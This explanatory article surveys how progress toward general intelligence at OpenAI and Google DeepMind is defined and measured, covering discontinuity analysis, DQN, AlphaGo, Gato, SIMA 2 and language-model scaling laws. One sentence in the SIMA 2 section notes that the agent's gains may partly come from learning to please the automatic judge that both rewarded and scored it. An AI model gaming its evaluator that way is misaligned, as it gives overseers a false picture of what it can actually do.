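# Incremental progress and breakthroughs toward general intelligence at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and how to measure them

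## What counts as general intelligence and as a breakthrough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers thought their field had become too narrow. Their standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Early versions of the goal included physical tasks such as making coffee. As robotics lagged behind computing, most researchers narrowed the goal to tasks a person can do at a computer, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general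 intelligence remains murky*.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, both pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whether their progress toward it has been incremental or has come in breakthroughs depends on what one measures and how one defines a breakthrough.

### How developers train and test AI systems

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with **pretraining**, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the text that follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that text slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to calculate and write code, because these help it predict text.

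In **reinforcement learning**, a system tries actions or answers, a scoring rule assigns rewards, and training makes the system more likely to repeat what earned them. The method suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as games or arithmetic. Developers have used it alone to train game-playing programs and after pretraining to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

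Researchers compare systems using **benchmarks**, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the engineer François Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because every team takes the same test and can easily repeat it. But he also says that the models that win public machine-learning contests are often too specialized to use on the real version of the problem.

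Saturation and contamination are further problems for almost every benchmark. A benchmark is **saturated** when the top systems score so near the maximum that it can no longer separate them or measure later improvement. It is **contaminated** when its questions, or near copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics questions, Science News pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its data. This access does not prove that the data shaped the model, but the score alone could not rule it out.

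### Three definitions of the goal

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this, one would list the tasks that employers pay for, weight them by value, and count those on which a system working alone does better than a person. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Manual work is economically valuable, so a system without a capable body might fail if manual tasks are included but pass if only office work counts. Tasks also lose value once machines do them cheaply, so the list changes during the measurement. The definition sets no condition on how a system acquires its skill, so a thousand separately trained programs would satisfy it as well as one flexible learner.

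OpenAI now relies on the definition less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported the change as a shift in emphasis from AGI toward questions of power.

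A much more abstract definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his colleague Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions of human intelligence and distilled them into one idea, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

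Here π is the agent, or the system being tested, and Υ is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or puzzle, that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps V finite. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every additional bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

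Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all be counted equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry the most weight.

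Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and earns little reward in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, since that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

A practical test would run a system through a large sample of simulated environments and add up the weighted results, but the weights depend on K, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a usable test was not straightforward and offered an approximation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts performance across many environments as a basis for defining intelligence but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them.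 The weighting matters because the simplest environments dominate the sum, and they may have little in common with anything people want done.

Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, at least on its own. Developers can "buy" skill, he argues, by giving a system unlimited training data or by building the solution into it. When a person plays chess well, it is reasonable to infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a program that reached the same level by another route. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving aside a weight for how much each task matters, a task contributes to the score roughly as follows:

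(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is how much the simplest solution to the training cases must change to work on the test cases. If that solution works unchanged, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. At equal skill and difficulty, a system that needed twice as much total information gets half the score.

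Chollet's position is almost the reverse of Legg and Hutter's, who say outright that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table of stored answers. For Chollet that difference is central, and a test of intelligence should use unfamiliar tasks and control for what the system already knows. He built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as such a test. But his formula, like theirs, relies on shortest-program lengths that nobody can compute, and a model's relevant experience is hard to measure when its training data includes much of the internet. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

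A model trained on detailed records of every office task that companies now pay for could satisfy OpenAI's charter by doing those tasks better than the staff. Its universal intelligence would depend on how well it performed in settings unlike an office. It might still score poorly on Chollet's measure, because most of its skill would come from those records.

Some researchers would reject all three approaches. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If Gopnik is right, any single score for general ability is an average of abilities that someone chose to include. DeepMind researchers have tried to reduce the problem by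 defining graded levels of AGI.

### Three senses of "breakthrough"

People use the word "breakthrough" for a new research idea, for a jump in some measured ability, and for a faster trend. A jump is a one-off gain well above the earlier trend, after which the old pace may resume. A faster trend is a lasting rise in the rate of improvement. In the history of technology, one of these has sometimes occurred without the others, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected many of the cases.

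AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-labeling contest in 2012, is among the best-known advances in modern AI. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) judged it to be only a few years ahead of the contest's previous trend. This comparison is weak because the contest had only two years of earlier results, but it suggests that a method can be influential without producing an enormous jump in the score.

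The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On many measures, nobody built a larger one for forty years, so the jump in size did not lead to a faster trend. There is also no obvious discovery behind it. As far as Grace could tell, the ship existed because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

The land speed record, by contrast, went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164 soon after the first jet-propelled vehicles appeared. But the new records followed one another so closely that none was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. A new kind of engine was behind this faster growth, but a large increase in money or staff could speed up progress in the same way without any new idea.

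All three can also occur together, though not always in the same event. In 1986 physicists found a type of superconductor (a material that conducts electricity without resistance) that existing theory had not led them to expect. Its working temperature was only modestly above the trend. The big jump came a year later from a related compound, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace noticed a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

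Reasoning models and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4 are recent candidates for breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as fast, on three of the four measures it examined. GPT-4 looks more like a jump followed by a pause. It led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a long lead may only mean that competitors were slow to release anything.

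### Measuring a jump in years

To compare jumps in ships, explosives and chess programs, AI Impacts measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain from each new record by the earlier annual rate, then subtracts the number of years that actually passed, to find how many years early the record came.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark has been rising by 10 points a year and is now 40. Six months later, a developer releases a model that scores 65. At the old rate, that 25-point gain would have taken two and a half years instead of half a year, so the discontinuity is two years. If the same model had appeared two and a half years after the score of 40, the discontinuity would be zero, even if the jump looked steep on a chart.

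The release alone cannot show whether the trend has become faster. If the best score a year later is 75, the old pace has resumed and the 25 points were a one-time jump. If it is 90, the pace may have changed permanently. AI Impacts generally waited for two surprisingly large gains in a row before it expected the faster rate to continue.

AI Impacts counted a discontinuity as substantial only if it amounted to at least ten years of progress, and as large only if it amounted to at least a hundred. On the invented benchmark, a model released six months after the last would have to gain 105 points to reach even the lower threshold, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. There can therefore be "no discontinuity" in this sense even when a model makes gains that people in the field would call dramatic.

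AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. It lists 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or noisy records, in which a surprising point means little, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly broke from an established trend. Ten events caused a clear break equal to at least a century's worth of progress. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental ballistic missile and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth of progress. Of the trends studied, 32% contained at least one such break.

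That share is best read as a loose upper limit, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had suggested were discontinuous. It also often relied on judgment to choose the earlier trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey with looser categories, placed 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" class. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but both suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

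Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018, and the most notable departure from trend it finds is a point in 2008 that was four years ahead. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, which falls inside that period, came when programs passed the best human player after a long climb, though it looked like a sudden change to the public. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play.

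Sometimes a threshold of this sort does produce a real jump in the measure. Airplanes gained speed and range more or less steadily after 1903, but none could fly the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. The first to do so crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day. Similarly, a model's score on a benchmark that gives credit only for complete solutions can stay flat while the model gets better at the separate steps, then jump.

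### How the choice of scale changes the picture

The size of a jump also depends on the trend assumed before it. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. But warships of the period seem to have followed a steeper curve that was accelerating toward a limit, and Grace estimates that the ship was roughly 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

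With AI benchmarks, the choice of units has a similar effect. Suppose that a developer releases one model a year and that each makes half as many mistakes as the one before:

| Release | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Times errors have halved | Rank, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 60% | 40% | 1 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 80% | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| Year 4 | 90% | 10% | 3 | 4 |
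| Year 5 | 95% | 5% | 4 | 5 |

A graph of this history by percentage of correct answers shows a leap of 40 points in the second year and then a slowdown, with only 5 points gained at the end. A graph of how many times errors have halved, which is a logarithmic scale, shows a straight line. Rank also rises by one each year, but it would do so whatever the size of the gaps between scores. The second model would still have moved up one place if it had scored 21%, and a developer could create extra steps by splitting one upgrade into several releases.

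Which of these scales is most useful depends on the purpose. Someone who checks each answer by hand may care mostly about the percentage of correct answers. Someone who wants to leave a system unattended may care more about a drop in errors from 10% to 5%, which halves the number of failures, than about the earlier gain of 40 points.

The same issue arises with a widely cited measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. If that length doubles at regular intervals, a chart in minutes curves upward and the newest model always seems to have made the largest jump, but a logarithmic chart shows a straight line. Epoch AI tested for acceleration on a logarithmic scale, so the speedup it reports is relative to growth that was already exponential.

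## DeepMind's game-playing systems, from Atari to Gato

DeepMind became known in the 2010s for programs that learned to play games. In the series that began with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, each new version needed less built-in human knowledge than the one before, so the learning method became more general. A **general learning method** can acquire many different skills if it is trained separately on each one. A **general trained system** is a single network, with one set of weights (its internal numbers), that has many skills at once. DeepMind's famous game players came from general methods, but each trained network could play only one game. In 2022, the company tried to build a general trained system, called Gato.

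### One method for many Atari games

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s, from the screen's pixels and the score, with no built-in description of objects such as balls, paddles or enemies.

The network looks at the last four screen images and estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, training moves that estimate toward

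r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the action earned and s′ is the new situation. The "max" term is the network's estimate of the value of the best action available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an action leads to a screen from which points usually follow, its estimated value rises. Over many games, the estimated values of the earlier moves that made those points possible rise too.

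Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings on seven games, with one small exception. The program normally acted on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible at that interval, so in that game it acted on every third frame.

In 2015 DeepMind reported results for 49 games in *Nature*. DQN scored more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them and beat the best earlier learning programs on 43. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN's mean score across a wider set of 57 games was 227.9% of the human score and its median was 79.1%. A few games with very high scores raised the mean, but DQN was still below the human level on more than half of the games. The median fell to 68.5% when each game began from a point taken from human play, which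 suggests that some of DQN's skill depended on familiar openings.

DQN also learned slowly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which improved on the method, describes training on 200 million frames per game, which took about a week on one graphics processor (GPU). At the console's 60 frames a second, that is 38 days of continuous play. The human tester had practiced each game for about two hours, but had a lifetime's experience of moving objects. Chollet defines intelligence as skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, and by that measure DQN would do much worse than its scores suggest.

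A network trained on one Atari game could not play another well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games. Scores nevertheless rose fast. By March 2016, the best programs' median score was well above the human level and their mean was around 600%, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) by the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He estimates that Atari programs were roughly comparable to people for only about two years.

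### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The board game Go has far too many possible positions for a program to examine them all. Early Go programs used separate hand-built modules for the opening, middle and end of the game, as *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* recounts. From 2006, programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program looks further ahead along the moves that seem most promising. To judge a position, it plays random moves until the game ends, repeats this many times, and counts how often each side wins.

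DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from games on the online server KGS, then improved by playing against versions of itself. The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, which helped AlphaGo judge where those moves led. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four to one in March 2016.

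AlphaGo was less general than its use of neural networks might suggest. Brundage points out that its search relied on some hand-designed features of Go positions, and that several of its developers were experts in computer Go. He would have found it more significant if DeepMind had got the same result by simply applying DQN to Go.

DeepMind's later systems removed most of this help:

| System | What DeepMind removed | What it still supplied |
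|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed Go features | The rules of Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Design choices that suited only Go | The rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules as a tool for looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and the score or result |

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. In each position, it searched ahead and usually found a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to prefer the move the search chose and to predict the game's winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo, according to *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), DeepMind's own account of its games research.

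AlphaZero applied the same procedure to three board games, and DeepMind later adapted it to mathematical proof as AlphaProof. AlphaZero still used the exact rules to work out which position would follow each move. MuZero learned this part too. One of its networks takes an internal summary of the situation and a possible move, and predicts the next summary and any reward. The summary only has to help the system predict rewards, good moves and the likely result, so it need not describe the whole board. MuZero could therefore plan ahead in both Atari and board games without being given the rules.

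These systems made the learning method steadily more general, but DeepMind still trained a new network for each game. An AlphaZero network that had mastered chess could not play Go.

### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

Computer Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should win about 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, or 76% for a 200-point gap. Measuring AlphaGo's lead in years of earlier progress requires a reliable series of ratings from before 2016, but the early part of that record is weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they seldom earned proper ratings.

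The record improved once programs began to play on KGS. According to *Computer Go*, the first programs to hold low dan ranks (those of advanced amateurs) on the full-sized board appeared in 2009, and the program Zen reached 5 dan in 2011. A year later Zen beat a top-ranked professional, Masaki Takemiya, with a head start of five stones. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) studied Go, chess and four other areas and found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over the years.

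Forecasts before AlphaGo's match differed widely. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought a victory like AlphaGo's was about another decade away. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance. That is a noticeable jump, but well below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

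DeepMind also used far more hardware than its rivals. Brundage looked at its tests of AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated around 2200, only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3000. Hardware alone produced this gap of 800 points, which means that the stronger player should win 99% of games. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two researchers at Facebook had raised their own neural-network program by two or three dan ranks in a few months.

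AlphaGo therefore looks somewhat like the Great Eastern, a steamship far larger than its rivals mainly because somebody decided to build it, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, does not. The published version of AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, and it ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, where the older program had needed 48. Training it took a great deal of computing, but its greater playing strength clearly did not come from using more hardware during games. Brundage had written the day before the Lee match that success through self-play alone would make him think the method was more general.

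Nobody seems to have settled how large AlphaGo's jump was after adjusting for hardware. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts listing this as a "particularly important" research project, but AI Impacts' later study of technological trends covered chess and not Go. Even a clear answer might be weak evidence about AGI. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a set of notes on the debate, summarizes the economist Robin Hanson's view that Go is a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks. A sudden gain in one game does not imply that a sudden gain across many tasks is likely.

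### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish between using one network design for many tasks and using one network with the same weights for all of them. They describe the first as much more common and name DQN and MuZero as examples. Their system, Gato, was an attempt at the second. One network of about 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

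DeepMind converted words, patches of images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes in sequence. Gato then learned to predict the next word or action, much as a language model learns to predict text. When it controlled a robot or played a game, it carried out the action it predicted, added the new observation to the sequence, and predicted the next action. It usually identified which task to perform from a short recording of the task being done well.

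Gato learned its games by imitating recordings of specialist agents, not by trial and error. DeepMind had already trained these agents, most of them on a single task. The team found it effective to use only attempts that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Much of Gato's breadth came from training one network to imitate many narrow specialists.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, where 0% is random behavior and 100% is the specialist's level. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, so the broader training seems to have made Gato worse at Atari, at least at that size.

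Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher on Gato, argued on Twitter in May 2022 that AGI was now "all about scale". His list of remaining problems included better memory, data and efficiency as well as larger networks. The Gato paper proposes a similar hypothesis more cautiously. Reed and colleagues compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights and found that the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data. But this comparison covered tasks on which the networks had trained, so it showed that a larger Gato would probably perform better on such tasks without showing that it would learn a new game easily.

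The evidence on new tasks was weaker. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data, then further trained a 364-million-parameter version of Gato on some demonstrations of each. If the earlier training had taught general skills, Gato should have learned these tasks faster than a network trained from scratch.

- On balancing a simulated pole and on a simulated robot assembly task, training on everything gave the best results. Training only on text and images gave no benefit on the first task and did harm on the second.
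- On a task of collecting apples in a 3D maze, earlier practice in similar mazes was enough to reach nearly the maximum reward, so the other data added no visible benefit.
- On the Atari game Boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do better than any of the others. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looked too different from the rest of the data.

The critics are therefore mostly right that Gato showed little transfer between tasks, but there was an exception in robotics. The team gave Gato 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, after training it only to stack red on blue. With some simulated examples added, it succeeded 60% of the time on the real robot, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded 0.5% of the time. Larger versions of Gato also adapted to simulated stacking from fewer examples. Gato could use what it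 had learned when a new task was similar to the old ones, but there was little sign of transfer between very different activities.

### Skill in unseen virtual worlds

DeepMind's SIMA project tests transfer more directly. SIMA agents see the screen, use a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follow instructions such as "open the map". Google DeepMind (2024) trained the first version on nine 3D games. When researchers left one game out of training, the agent did nearly as well on that game, on average, as an agent trained only on it.

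This result looked less impressive after a harder test. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) reports that the first agent completed only two of 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, an open-world building game it had not trained on. Its successor, SIMA 2, completed 26. SIMA 2 also did more than ten percentage points better than the first agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game the researchers chose partly because it was new.

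SIMA 2 starts from Gemini, Google's general language model, which DeepMind trained further on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. Its skill seems to have depended on both Gemini's general knowledge and the practice in games. Without the gameplay training, the small version of Gemini on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the more powerful Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The first SIMA, by contrast, had plenty of practice with a keyboard and mouse but failed to recognize a campfire that looked different in ASKA. SIMA 2's knowledge from text and images helped it act in a new setting, which is the kind of transfer that Gato mostly lacked.

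People who had played other video games but never ASKA or Minecraft succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that its agent is approaching a first-time player's level, but warns against a direct comparison because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often searched in the wrong places. The larger difference is that the human players learned so much within two or three tasks that the researchers could no longer count them as beginners.

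SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game, but only through further training. In ASKA, one copy of Gemini set it tasks and another scored its attempts out of 100. It passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first, and all of them after several rounds of training. The result is promising for the learning method, but the same kind of automatic judge supplied both the training reward and the reported score, so some of the improvement may come from learning to get high scores from that judge rather than from doing the tasks better.

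Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), calls the agent "a significant step in the direction of Artificial General Intelligence" but lists long tasks, precise control and a short memory among its weaknesses. Training on gameplay also lowered the model's score by about 15% on a set of competition mathematics problems and by nearly 20% on a set of difficult science questions.

In October 2026 DeepMind reported a much longer feat in Minecraft. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of a general coding agent one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon at the end of the game. They succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. No one assigned them roles or gave them a strategy. To find the hidden fortress that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two magical objects that fly toward the fortress,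 recorded their paths and calculated that they would cross at a point 43 meters from the right room.

The planning was impressive, but this was a different test from SIMA 2's. The agents wrote short programs for an existing software library and never saw the screen. The library reported the exact position of every nearby block and creature, even behind solid rock, and could plan a walking route. This software, or **harness**, handled much of the perception and movement. Gemini's training data also included a great deal about Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues say that this single run, on the Easy setting, does not show whether the model can play a game it has never seen, and that playing from pixels remains much harder. Interactive puzzle games without instructions are a closer test of whether a model can play an unfamiliar game.

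DeepMind is now working with an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game whose players have built alliances and an economy over more than 20 years. Moufarek and Bolton say playing it requires learning new skills without forgetting old ones, remembering far more than current models can, and following plans that last weeks, months or even years.

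## GPT-3 and GPT-4: steady scaling and sudden abilities

While DeepMind trained its game players, OpenAI built the GPT series of language models, each of which handles many kinds of written tasks. GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) are the versions people most often call breakthroughs. Their average error in predicting text followed trends OpenAI had already measured in smaller models, but some of their abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers still disagree about how much of that suddenness comes from the models rather than from how people score them.

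### Scaling laws

A language model's **pretraining loss** is its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 80%, its loss would be 0.22.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (another word for a network's weights) to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss L falls as a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two are not holding the model back:

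L(N) = (N₀ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ ÷ D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute, the amount of calculation used in training. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants fitted to the results. Under a power law, multiplying an input by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters, for example, cuts the loss to about 95% of its previous value, whether the model is small or large. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

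The network's shape mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the curves, but they noted that the curves must eventually flatten because text is never perfectly predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slopes can vary with conditions.

In 2022 DeepMind corrected an important part of the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models: with ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that combines the two:

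L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The N term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times as large. They traced the disagreement partly to the earlier team using one training schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they should have.

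DeepMind tested the new recipe with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It took about as much compute to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Other teams have since confirmed that data and parameters should grow together, although the best ratio depends on the quality of the data, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

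Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. By Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it trained on. Chinchilla's improvement was therefore a one-off gain from using the same amount of compute better, which the earlier scaling law had not predicted.

### What GPT-3 did that GPT-2 could not

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes its training as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's, with almost the same network design. Its loss stayed close to the power law as compute grew by two more orders of magnitude.

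Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights, an ability called **in-context learning**. A user might list a few English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated English word, and the model would continue the pattern. DeepMind's DQN, by contrast, had to be trained separately on each Atari game.

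OpenAI had already tried the idea with GPT-2, but the results were poor. GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. GPT-3 scored 14.6% from an instruction alone and 29.9% with worked examples in the prompt, though a fine-tuned model reached 36.6%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, higher than the best fine-tuned systems.

Examples in the prompt also helped large models more than small ones. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues showed the models some completed passages first, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20%, while GPT-3's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Someone who had tested only the smallest model might have concluded that examples reduce accuracy.

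Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, only learning a new task would show much intelligence. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, although the team found little effect on most scores. GPT-3's method and loss continued earlier trends, but it changed what people could do with a language model. Two years before Gato, GPT-3 used one set of weights to do dozens of text tasks, some of them better than specialized systems.

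### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

On most tasks, GPT-3's scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic was an exception. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases from several developers and defined an ability as **emergent** if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Typically, the score stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it.

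| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Doing better on math word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

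GPT-3 did no better than chance on the task in the last row, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design might be the reason, since it reads text in only one direction. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and far more compute, so GPT-3's failure was a misleading sign of what such a design could do.

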